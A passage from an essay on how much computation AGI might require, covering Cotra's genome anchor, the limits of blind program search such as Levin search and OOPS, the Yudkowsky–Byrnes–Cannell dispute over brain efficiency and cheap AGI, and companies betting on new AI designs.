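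Evolution therefore searched among compact recipes for growing brains rather than among all possible brains. The genome anchor is based on the assumption that researchers could do the same. The model still runs at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, but it has only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters to learn. The horizon is long, from one year to 32, because researchers have to test how well each version learns over a large part of a lifetime. Cotra's median estimate is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

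With a typical horizon of 1.7 × 10^8 seconds, or a little over five years, a single test takes

10^16 × 1.7 × 10^8 = 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The median is enough for about two billion such tests, or between two and three per parameter. Cotra's own scaling rule requires 28 per parameter, which gives about 4 × 10^34 FLOP at the central values.

She doubts that researchers could soon build a model like this. Each parameter would have to control about 13 million FLOP per second, compared with about 30 in her brain-sized neural network. Designing it might require knowing how DNA directs the growth of a brain, or inventing something equally good. Even with a suitable design, there is little evidence that gradient descent could search such a compact space, where one small change might affect the whole brain.

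Cotra finds it more plausible that researchers would train an ordinary, much larger network, mostly on tasks with quick feedback, and that the genome's size indicates only how many long tests they would also need. About a billion long tests would then be enough to teach the network how to learn.

### A test with video games

Cotra checked the genome anchor on a smaller problem: how much would it cost to train a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person? She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model running at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, a tenth of a mouse brain. An ordinary network with 3 × 10^9 parameters would need

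3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, that is $200 million. It was no surprise that nobody had spent so much on a game player. If the cost depended on the size of the genome instead, the model would be much cheaper. A mouse's genome is about as large as ours, and with one data point per byte the sum is

3,600 × 10^11 × 7.5 × 10^8 = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

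or about $2.7 million (Cotra's text has $2.25 million). Plenty of companies could have paid that, yet no such model existed, and Cotra took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

The test is less severe than it looks because it assumes only one data point per parameter. Her scaling rule requires 28, which raises the price to about $77 million, much closer to the amount whose absence didn't surprise her.

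Language models have weakened the test further. Gwern's *Scaling hypothesis* describes how GPT-3 could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. This is called in-context learning. Cotra knew about it in 2020 but gave it little weight, because a person could do the tasks in under a minute without having to learn anything.

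GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word, with feedback at every word, yet it acquired some ability to learn from examples. Cotra's calculation assumed that a model would get better at learning games only through tests lasting an hour each. If training with quick feedback can produce this ability instead, the absence of a game-playing model costing $2.7 million in 2020 is weak evidence of how much computation learning to learn requires.

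This doesn't support the idea of a genome-sized model. GPT-3's final run took about as much computation as the low-compute game player would have, but GPT-3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the genome has bytes. In-context learning is better evidence for the short-horizon neural network anchor. Since GPT-3, the largest training runs have grown to about 50 times the size of the $200 million run in Cotra's example, so a language model that mastered new games as fast as a person would fit her calculation for ordinary networks just as well. A fair test of the genome anchor would now need a model with fewer than a billion parameters.

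### Who does the work

The estimates differ mainly in how much researchers have to know before the computation starts.

| Anchor | What researchers already have | What the computation still has to find | Cotra's median FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A learning algorithm about as good as the brain's | What one person learns while growing up | 10^27 (10^28 after her adjustment) |
| Neural network, short horizon | A general design that improves with size, and tasks with quick feedback | Values for about 3 × 10^14 parameters | 10^31 |
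| Genome | A compact space of designs that contains a good learner, and a way to search it | The right design in that space, using tests that last years | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A general design, and tasks that take hours to judge | Values for about 3 × 10^14 parameters | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | A general design, but no quick way to judge progress | The same values, including a better way of learning | 10^38 |
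| Evolution | Almost nothing, perhaps a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells | The design of the brain and its ability to learn | 10^41 |

The genome anchor gives a lower compute estimate than the medium-horizon network, even though its tests last thousands of times longer, because it has about 400,000 times fewer parameters to set. Narrowing the search can therefore save more computation than shortening each test.

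The lifetime anchor gives the lowest estimate because it includes only the compute for an AGI's final training run and leaves out the search for the learning algorithm.

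## How far can blind search over programs reach?

The simplest way to find a learning algorithm would be to try every possible program, shortest first, until one passed a test of intelligence. Such a search would require no insight into how intelligence works, but each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to try.

### Levin's universal search

A blind search can't run each program to completion before starting the next, because some programs never stop and no general method can tell which ones. The computer scientist Leonid Levin found a way around this in 1973. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, introduces his idea with two programs. If you don't know which will solve a problem faster, you can run both at half speed and wait at most twice as long as the faster one would take alone. Levin search does the same with all possible programs, but gives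 shorter ones more time.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sets out a version for an ordinary computer, which works like this:

1. Choose a time budget of T steps.
2. Run each program for T × 2^-l steps, where l is its length in bits. If T is 1,024, a 5-bit program gets 32 steps, a 10-bit program gets one, and longer programs get none.
3. Check every answer, and stop if one is correct.
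4. Otherwise double T and start again.

The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so their shares never add up to more than T. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the limit on the total cost:

**total steps ≤ 2^l × (running time + checking time)**

Here l is the length of any program that solves the problem. Suppose finding an answer with a 20-bit program and checking it takes 1,000 steps in total. Since 2^20 is about a million, Levin search takes about a billion steps. Starting again after each round multiplies that by at most four.

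Levin search is at most a fixed number of times slower than any other program for the same problem, however large the problem gets. If a 20-bit program could factor large numbers quickly, Levin search would factor them at most a few million times more slowly, without anyone having to discover the program first. But the maximum slowdown grows with the length of the other program, and for a 500-bit program it is 2^500, or about 10^150. Schmidhuber reports in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that Levin himself considered 2^500 finite only in a mathematical sense.

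The guarantee is also useful only where answers are quick to check. Anyone can check two factors by multiplying them, but there is no equally quick test for general intelligence. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts Levin search to candidates that have to behave well in a changing situation instead of giving one answer. The adapted search has to run each candidate several times to rule out luck, which takes more compute.

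### Two attempts to escape the factor

Hutter's own method avoids multiplying the running time by 2^l. It runs three processes side by side. The first lists mathematical proofs and picks out those showing that a program solves the problem within a certain time. The second works out which of these programs will be fastest on the case at hand. The third runs the fastest program found so far and gets 80% of the computing time.

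On large enough problems, this method takes about five times as long as the fastest program that has such a proof. But it has to find the proof first, and the time needed doubles with each additional bit of the proof's length. By Hutter's formula, a 1,000-bit proof would add more than 10^302 steps. The method also needs an exact mathematical statement of the problem, and Hutter writes that it doesn't help at all with poorly specified ones. He does formally define an intelligent agent, and he gives an algorithm that outperforms every agent limited to l bits and t steps. But that algorithm takes about t × 2^l steps, which also grows exponentially with l.

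Schmidhuber tried to reduce the factor by reusing earlier solutions. His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) works through a series of tasks and keeps each solution it finds. It then spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest solution and half on new programs, which can copy parts of earlier solutions.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, but a short program that calls itself can solve the puzzle for any number of disks. On a desktop computer, OOPS couldn't get beyond three disks in a week. He then gave it an easier task first, writing a row of 1s followed by equally many 2s, which also has a short solution that calls itself. OOPS solved that in about a third of a day. Within about three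 more days, it found a ten-instruction program that solved the Towers of Hanoi for every size up to 30 disks. The whole run tested about 94 billion program beginnings.

Schmidhuber's probabilities show how much help the search had. The core of the solution is seven instructions long, chosen from the 73 in his language. If all 73 are equally likely, the chance of picking the right seven is 9 × 10^-14, the same as guessing 43 bits correctly. After the easier task, the chance of the complete program was 9 × 10^-11, or 33 bits. With hindsight, he could have offered OOPS only the seven instructions it needed, which would have raised the chance of the core to about one in a million, or 20 bits. A person had also supplied part of the answer, because the language already contained an instruction for moving a disk.

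OOPS can't invent easier tasks to learn from, and a badly chosen series of tasks can make the search slower than it would be without them. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the limit set by physics, might find an additional 200-bit program in a minute. Additional 300-bit programs would be out of reach for centuries.

### How many bits a budget buys

The length of program that a blind search can reach is roughly

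**bits = log2(budget ÷ cost of testing one program)**

A budget of 10^26 FLOP, about the size of a frontier training run, is enough for roughly 2^86 single steps. If testing a program takes one second of brain-scale computation, or 10^15 FLOP, the budget covers 10^11 programs, which is every program up to about 36 bits long. If each test takes as much computation as a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, the budget covers 100 programs.

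| Budget | FLOP | Bits, at 1 FLOP per test | Bits, at 10^15 per test | Bits, at 10^24 per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU for a year | 10^22 | 73 | 23 | less than one test |
| Frontier training run | 10^26 | 86 | 36 | 7 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 136 | 86 | 56 |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 | 199 | 149 | 120 |

A one-kilobyte program, about a third of a page of text, has 8,000 bits, so there are about 10^2408 possible programs of that length. The human genome has about 6 × 10^9 bits, and the number of possible genomes of that length has 1.8 billion digits.

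The fifteen orders of magnitude between a frontier run and the evolution anchor therefore matter very little to a blind search, because they add only 50 bits, or about six characters of program text. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, calculated a more extreme case while asking how complex the first living thing could have been. If each of the Earth's 10^50 atoms had tried a new arrangement every nanosecond for a billion years, the total would be about 3 × 10^75 arrangements, enough to cover every possibility in 250 bits. Using the size and age of the observable universe instead raises this to 360 bits.

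A program can also pass a short test without being intelligent. A test of 30 yes-or-no questions has about a billion possible sets of answers, so a search through all 36-bit programs would probably find one that just prints the right set. Such a program would be shorter than an 8,000-bit AGI unless the test had at least 8,000 questions whose answers no simpler rule could predict. A search over longer programs therefore needs a more demanding test, which makes the right-hand columns of the table more realistic than the single-step column.

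### A random program generator in the 1980s

People sometimes claim that a random number generator connected to a compiler, which turns program text into something a machine can run, could have produced an AGI in the 1980s. This is true in principle if at least one AGI program would have fitted on a computer of the time, because a program is a finite string of bits and a random generator has some chance of producing any such string.

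Suppose that a million computers had each tried a thousand random programs a second for ten years. Together they would have tried 3 × 10^17 programs, or about 2^58. If exactly one program of one kilobyte works, the chance of finding it was

2^58 ÷ 2^8000 ≈ 10^-2391

There may be many ways to write an AGI, but even 10^1000 different working one-kilobyte programs would raise the search's chance of success only to 10^-1391. The search would have had a good chance only if about one random program in 3 × 10^17 were an AGI. In a language like Schmidhuber's, those are the odds of guessing nine instructions in a row, only two more than the core of his program for the Towers of Hanoi contains.

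Nobody knows how common AGI programs are, so these figures don't prove that the chance was negligible. But the claim is plausible only if AGI programs are extremely common among random programs or extremely short. Some people argue that the necessary algorithm is short, but they usually mean thousands of bits rather than 58.

A successful program would probably have gone unnoticed anyway. A computer that runs a million steps a second needs about 32 years to do one second of brain-scale computation. If it tries a thousand programs a second, it runs each one for only a thousand steps.

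### Why evolution could not have been blind

The physicist Eric Baum applied this kind of counting to evolution in his 2004 book *What is Thought?* (quoted in Palermo 2020, *Book Review*). He guessed that about 10^35 creatures lived and died in the search that led to humans. That is enough to try all strings of a little over 100 bits, but he put the useful content of human DNA at 80 million bits, so evolution can't have found it by trying strings at random.

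The argument hardly depends on the number of creatures. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum 2008) uses Smith's figure of 10^44, while Cotra's estimate of the worm population implies about 10^31 lives. These numbers differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, but the string lengths they allow range only from 103 to 146 bits.

Baum then supposed that a better method could find the best program of n bits after looking at only n^4 possibilities. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10^31 possibilities, which 10^35 creatures could have covered. The exponent of four is only an illustration. With an exponent of five, the search would need 3 × 10^39 creatures, which is more than Baum's first estimate of the number of creatures but less than his second. Palermo also doubts that evolution was a search for a best program, since it's unclear whether humans or ants are fitter. This weakens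 the comparison with n^4, but not the conclusion that blind search was impossible.

Evolution could do better because it kept partial successes. Imagine building a one-kilobyte program in 400 pieces of 20 bits each. If every correct piece produces a visible improvement, the search has to try about a million versions of each piece:

400 × 2^20 ≈ 4 × 10^8 tests

At 10^15 FLOP per test, this search takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's training run. If the program shows no improvement until all 400 pieces are in place, the search needs about 10^2408 tests. The program is the same length in both cases, so length alone is a poor guide to how hard a program is to find.

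Chaitin (2010), in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, found a similar gap in a mathematical model where programs evolve to name ever larger numbers. Reaching the largest number that an N-bit program can name takes about 2^N mutations by exhaustive search, roughly N^2 when random improvements accumulate, and about N when someone picks the mutations in the best order. For N = 8,000, accumulating improvements reduces the number of mutations from about 10^2408 to about 64 million. The model relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no real computer can do. Chaitin describes his work as a sketch of a possible theory.

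Changing one character in a program usually breaks it. Yampolskiy argued in 2018 that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch because working programs are scattered through a vast space, with no series of small improvements leading to them.

Baum thinks DNA escapes this problem because it is concise. A single mutation can give a fly an extra pair of wings. When a mutation changes the shape of a bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it. If each of the four needed its own one-in-a-million mutation at the same time, the improvement would turn up once in 10^24 births instead of once in a million. Evolution also had to produce this way of building bodies, and it had billions of years to do so. Baum considers simulating the whole process hopeless. He suggests that people divide a problem into parts and let an automatic search assemble a solution to each part from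 a few ready-made pieces.

### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all search methods, including blind search, perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. The theorems therefore seem to count against any clever search.

For example, suppose 1,000 designs are lined up so that their scores rise steadily to a single peak and then fall. Comparing two neighbours near the middle shows which half contains the peak, and repeating this on the remaining half about ten times finds the peak with about 20 tests. If the scores are shuffled at random, comparing two designs reveals nothing about the others, so any 20 tests have a 2% chance of including the best one, however the searcher chooses them. The theorems average over every possible shuffling, and almost all of these have no pattern to exploit.

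Schmidhuber objects that real problems don't come from such a uniform mixture. They tend to resemble one another, and almost all of computer science deals with the few kinds with regularities a program can use. The theorems therefore don't show that finding an AGI requires blind search, or that a general intelligence can't work well in the real world. They do rule out any search method that beats blind search on every problem. Gradient descent, for instance, works only where small changes to the parameters give useful information about which way to go.

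Anyone proposing a small-scale search therefore has to explain how it would improve on blind search. With one-second tests, 10^26 FLOP is enough to search 36 of the 8,000 bits in a one-kilobyte program. The remaining 7,964 bits have to come from the choice of programming language, earlier solutions, or tests that reward partial success.

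## Is there a simple algorithm that needs little compute?

A blind search can't find a program thousands of bits long, but someone who understood how intelligence works could write most of it directly. That program might need far less computation than a brain or a large language model. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, make the fullest case for this, though neither welcomes the conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes expects that once someone works out the right design, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train an AI smarter than any person.

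### Knowledge in place of computation

Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the amount of computation an AGI requires depends on how much its builders know. In the same way, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a million one by one takes 999,999 additions, but someone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 needs only one addition, one multiplication and one division. Forecasters can extend a graph of computing power into the future, but they know almost nothing about how much of it an AGI would take at each level of knowledge. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can date AGI by taking an amount of computation from biology and predicting when computers will reach it.

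Karnofsky replied that the comparison with evolution is a small part of Cotra's report and serves mainly as an upper bound. He finds that bound reasonable no matter how much engineers' methods differ from evolution's. Yudkowsky's view is compatible with the bound, since he expects good engineers to need much less compute.

The disagreement is mainly about the lower estimates, most of which assume networks like those of 2020. Jacob Cannell, a forecaster who disputes much of what Yudkowsky says about the brain, thinks Yudkowsky's objection to this assumption is his best point. Cannell considers forecasting AGI by scaling up GPT-3 as unwise as forecasting it by scaling up the neural networks of 2005. Cotra says her probabilities apply to the algorithms of 2020, and she expects better algorithms to shift them towards lower amounts of compute in later years, possibly below 10^23 FLOP.

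### Could a computer think with fewer operations than a brain?

Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled enough designer could build a mind as powerful as a human one that performs fewer operations per second than the brain. One of his reasons is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and by a rule of thumb in neuroscience, anything the brain does on the timescale of perception takes no more than 100 steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A computer chip can perform billions of steps one after another, so it can use methods that the brain can't.

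Looking up a word in a sorted list of a million words shows how this can save work. A computer can compare the word with the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons, one after another. A machine with time for only one step would have to make all million comparisons at once, 50,000 times as many.

But the brain has time for 20 steps, so it could use the quick method too. The advantage appears only where thinking would benefit from much longer chains of steps, and nobody knows how often it would. AI chips also get most of their speed from performing many operations at once. An H100 reaches 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s by performing about a million operations per clock cycle, at roughly two billion cycles a second. A program that had to perform one operation at a time would match a 10^15 FLOP/s brain on that chip only if it needed 500,000 times fewer operations than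 the brain.

Yudkowsky also points out that synapses are noisy and less precise than transistors, so adding two 16-bit numbers exactly would take more synapses than transistors. This is true of arithmetic, but today's neural networks run well with coarse 8-bit numbers, so much of what they do seems to need little precision.

Yudkowsky's remaining reason is that the brain wastes energy. ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes the fuel for cells, is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. Neurons are much younger, and they have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again. He estimates that the brain uses half a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. The brain's software for general intelligence is younger still, so he expects it to be far from optimal as well.

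Cannell thinks this is wrong, and that brains are close to the practical limits of efficiency. He puts the practical minimum for a reliable switch at about 10^-18 joules, roughly 350 times the Landauer limit. At 20 watts and 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain spends 2 × 10^-14 joules on each FLOP. If a FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 switchings, as Erdil assumed for evolution, then

2 × 10^-14 ÷ (100 to 1,000 × 10^-18) = 20 to 200

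so the brain would use 20 to 200 times Cannell's minimum, far less than Yudkowsky's half a million. With a brain rate of 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, it would be about at the minimum. The brain's efficiency therefore can't be settled without knowing how much computation it does.

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky on this. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he observes that a nerve fibre uses energy to carry a signal from one place to another, although the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for doing so. He sees no good reason to expect that evolution came within a factor of 100 of the limit.

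The dispute over the brain's energy efficiency matters less to how much compute AGI needs than the effort put into it suggests. A brain could use the least possible energy for every operation and still need a thousand times more operations than a better algorithm would. Cannell answered this by noting that Yudkowsky had offered wasted energy as evidence of general inefficiency. That is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's evidence, but it doesn't show that the brain's algorithm is good.

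Even if a design that needs far less compute exists, people may not find it soon. Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that human ingenuity might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. Yudkowsky guessed that people would take a hundred or a thousand years to get close to that efficiency. Byrnes doubts the claim about the 286 because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which is probably too little to hold what a person knows about the world.

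### One learning algorithm, repeated across the cortex

Byrnes thinks that large language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that the human cortex proves such a core exists. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The genome is too small to hold a separate design for each skill. Our ancestors also evolved little after they split from those of chimpanzees, yet the same brain went on to invent farming, science and computers. An ordinary person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours.

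Language models learn mainly by imitating human text. Byrnes contrasts this with the children who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. He expects that a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but the theories conflict, and researchers have built only toy simulations from them. Byrnes argues that if one of the theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that does everything the cortex does.

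The brain's design may be more complex than the genome's size suggests. The genome holds 6 × 10^9 bits, which is tiny compared with the information in the brain's wiring but enormous compared with the few dozen bits that blind search can find. Even if only a thousandth of the genome described the learning algorithm, that would be 6 million bits, or about 250 pages of program text. People would have to discover most of this by understanding the brain. Byrnes expects that once they understand the broad outline, they can fill in the details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

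Evolution may also have tuned many parts of the brain instead of finding one good algorithm. On this view, a baby's brain resembles a system that has already trained for millions of lifetimes. Byrnes accepts that evolution adjusted some settings and the wiring layout, but he thinks a small team could find good values by trial and error. Newborns' preference for face-like patterns suggests that at least some of the tuning affects what a brain pays attention to. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), suggests that people may only be better at learning things relevant to the human world. In that case, copying the cortex alone would miss part of what makes children learn quickly.

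Karnofsky guesses that a simple network with random starting values won't learn as efficiently as a person does. He expects that it would need extensive training first, though he called this far from obvious and said some AI scientists think the opposite. Gwern makes a stronger claim in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, describing intelligence as enough computation applied to a search over programs, where the best program is relatively long. If that is correct, computation is needed to find the content of intelligence as well as to run it, and there is no short program to discover instead.

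Cannell agrees with Byrnes that evolution found one design that scales, but doubts that the design contains a major secret. He regards the human brain as a standard primate brain with more neurons and a longer childhood, since our ancestors had too little time to evolve a new architecture. He thinks total training computation explains most differences in ability. He estimates lifetime computation at about 10^17 operations for a honeybee, 2 × 10^21 for a cat, 2 × 10^22 for a raven and 10^25 for a human. GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23, falls between the raven and the human. An AGI trained with a thousandth of GPT-3's computation would be a striking exception to this pattern.

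The pattern is suggestive, but Cannell chose only 17 examples and ranked their abilities by judgement, and most of the artificial systems do one kind of task. GPT-6 Astra's training run used nearly a hundred times as much computation as his figure for a human lifetime, yet people still dispute whether Astra is an AGI. If it isn't, something other than the amount of computation must explain why it falls short. Cannell allows that AGI may need new algorithms, but he thinks ideas are plentiful and the computation to test them is scarce.

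### From $10 million to a gaming PC

Byrnes first estimated the cost of training in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). For the sake of argument, he assumed that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, and that people don't yet understand it but eventually will. He doesn't fully hold these assumptions. Given them, he thought it plausible (a chance of over 25%) that training would cost less than $10 million, roughly the 2019 price of the lifetime anchor's 10^24 FLOP. He expects as few as one or two full training runs, plus many small tests.

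Cotra multiplied the lifetime anchor by a thousand, partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than natural counterparts. Byrnes objects that this counts the inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need to match a brain, and a computer performing 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule would use 200 kilowatts to supply it, ten thousand times as much power as a brain. Byrnes is right about that comparison, but Cotra also relied on the fact that existing models need far more data than people. Byrnes can answer this point only by assuming a new algorithm.

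He thinks the correction should go the other way, because running an algorithm directly takes less compute than simulating the neurons that run it. Suppose 30 neurons pass a wave of activity around a loop. A simulation has to track every neuron and connection, whereas a program could produce the same rhythm with one line that calculates a sine.

His 2023 post gives a larger example from video games. In 2011 a programmer struggled to make an exact software copy of the Super Nintendo run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, although the console's own chip ran at about 3 megahertz. Rougher copies had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Giving up exactness cut the required clock speed by a factor of about 120, but even the rough copies needed a chip about eight times faster than the console's.

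In the same post, Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AGI at human speed. The AGI would have to match the mathematician John von Neumann at science, and Byrnes allows three years of improvements after the method becomes widely known. He counts 10^13 to 10^14 signals through synapses per second, thinks one FLOP per signal is enough, and treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a conservative upper limit. The card is rated at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

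A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the card reaches such speeds only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers. Brain activity is sparse, with most synapses idle at any moment, so a program that imitated it could run far below the card's rated speed.

Memory is another problem. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of its own memory, so it couldn't hold 100, but Byrnes kept his figure of 75%.

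Cannell estimates that training would need about 1,000 GPUs, because of memory. As Byrnes understands him, compressing a brain's memories to fit on one card would greatly increase the computation needed to use them. Byrnes replied by comparing the brain to GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. If a tenth of the cortex does work similar to GPT-3's and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought. Byrnes estimated that one step of GPT-3's training takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much. The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter gives about 10^12, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. His point still holds, but only if a thought is comparable to a step of text prediction.

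For training, Byrnes reasons that raising a person to the age of 20 takes 20 times as much computation as a year of adult work. At his upper limit for the brain, that comes to

10^14 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds × 20 ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

By 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*, he was guessing that one gaming card would be enough for training too, using a thousandth of the computation that went into the language models of 2022. Training DeepMind's Chinchilla, one of those models, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A single H100 could do a thousandth of that in about three weeks.

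| Estimate | Training FLOP | H100 GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes 2025, a thousandth of Chinchilla | 6 × 10^20 | 0.06 |
| Byrnes 2023, 20 years at 10^14 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^22 | 6 |
| Byrnes 2021, $10 million at 2019 prices | up to 10^24 | up to 100 |
| Cannell, one human lifetime | 10^25 | 1,000 |
| Cotra, lifetime anchor multiplied by a thousand | 10^27 | 100,000 |

### If AGI were cheap, someone would have built it

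Cotra gave zero probability to anything below 10^23 FLOP, which includes the two lowest figures in the table. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. Cotra argues that AI companies could easily have paid that much, or many times more, for a transformative model, so the fact that none had trained one by 2020 is evidence that one would take more compute. She also reduced the probability of amounts from there up to 10^27 FLOP. The reduction shrinks steadily on a logarithmic scale, so 10^25 FLOP keeps half its original probability before she rescales the total to 100%.

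The adjustment removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor's distribution, 10% for the short-horizon network, and less than 5% for each of the others. Cotra then gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. A transformative model that needed little compute would also have meant that markets had badly mispriced AI companies. The yearly value of AI would have jumped from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, with hardly anything in between. Cotra would have expected AI to be worth far more already if so little compute were enough, though she doesn't think markets are always efficient or progress always smooth.

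Byrnes answers that companies can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. Their failure to build an AGI for $10 million shows that the algorithms they know won't produce one at that price. Cotra's estimates are for known algorithms, so her adjustment can be right without ruling out his view.

Researchers have been looking for better algorithms all along, so their failure to find an AGI that needs little compute is some evidence that no such design exists. The strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search has been. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that such a design exists. If researchers had a 30% chance of finding it by now, their failure lowers your probability to 41%. If they had a 90% chance, it falls to 9%.

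The less compute a simple algorithm is claimed to need, the stronger the objection that someone should have found it already. At 2019 prices, 10^24 FLOP cost $10 million, and Byrnes's lowest estimate, 6 × 10^20 FLOP, cost about $6,000. If the compute a dollar buys grew tenfold every 6.7 years, both would have cost roughly a thousand times more around 1999. Nobody would have spent $10 billion on an experiment then, but a large company could have spent $6 million. Anyone who accepts Byrnes's lowest estimate therefore has to explain why people with enough hardware failed for about 25 years, compared with perhaps ten years for 10^24 FLOP.

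In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear long after they first become possible. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a redesigned baseball bat from 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. But few people were working on suitcase wheels, whereas companies have spent billions of dollars on AI. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is better, because a proof could be elegant and still be very hard to find. Mathematicians have failed to prove this conjecture about prime numbers despite the promise of lasting fame and a million-dollar prize.

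The same comparison makes it hard to predict when the discovery will come. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* saw no reason to expect it within five or ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. Another replied that enough computation for such experiments has only recently become cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists past discoveries that led to today's chatbots, including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. AGI may not be far away if it needs only one more advance of that size, but those dates are a poor guide if it needs something as different from language models as Byrnes believes.

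Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years. He thinks most of the work is in getting the new design to do anything impressive, and that another 0 to 30 person-years would then take it past human level. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed, arguing that turning even a simple core into working algorithms could take a long time.

### Who is betting on a new design?

Several researchers have left large AI companies to look for alternatives to language models, and many of them want systems that learn from less experience. A reporter for Transformer had to complete 50 hours of supervised driving to get a licence, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and still sometimes drives in circles for no apparent reason. The comparison somewhat understates how much experience people need, since a teenager has already spent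 years learning how objects move.

Some of the new companies work on world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment and how an action would change it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, favours a version that compresses its input into a summary and predicts how the summary will change, so it can ignore irrelevant detail instead of predicting every pixel or word. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on learning by trial and error, wants systems to learn entirely from their own experience, without imitating people.

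| Company | Reported funding | Approach | What there is to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | over $1 billion | World models that plan actions | Earlier work at Meta, where a robot moved objects it hadn't seen before |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | over $1 billion | Trial and error without human data | No product yet; Silver's earlier AlphaZero mastered several board games |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | $1 billion | World models | Interactive video with a weak grasp of physics |
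| Odyssey | $310 million | World models | Models its chief executive compares to GPT-2, from 2019 |
| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | $13.5 million | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | A strong, light lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing |

None of these companies has yet shown a general system that learns as efficiently as a person. Two Transformer journalists gave the lattice problem to the language model Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar result, though they admitted they weren't experts. The board games AlphaZero plays have exact rules and a clear winner, which most real tasks lack.

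Most of these bets are not on small-scale AGI either. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the present as a return to "the age of research again, just with big computers". World models will need much more data to improve, preferably first-person video of everyday tasks. Some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, $1 billion would pay for about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4's training run.

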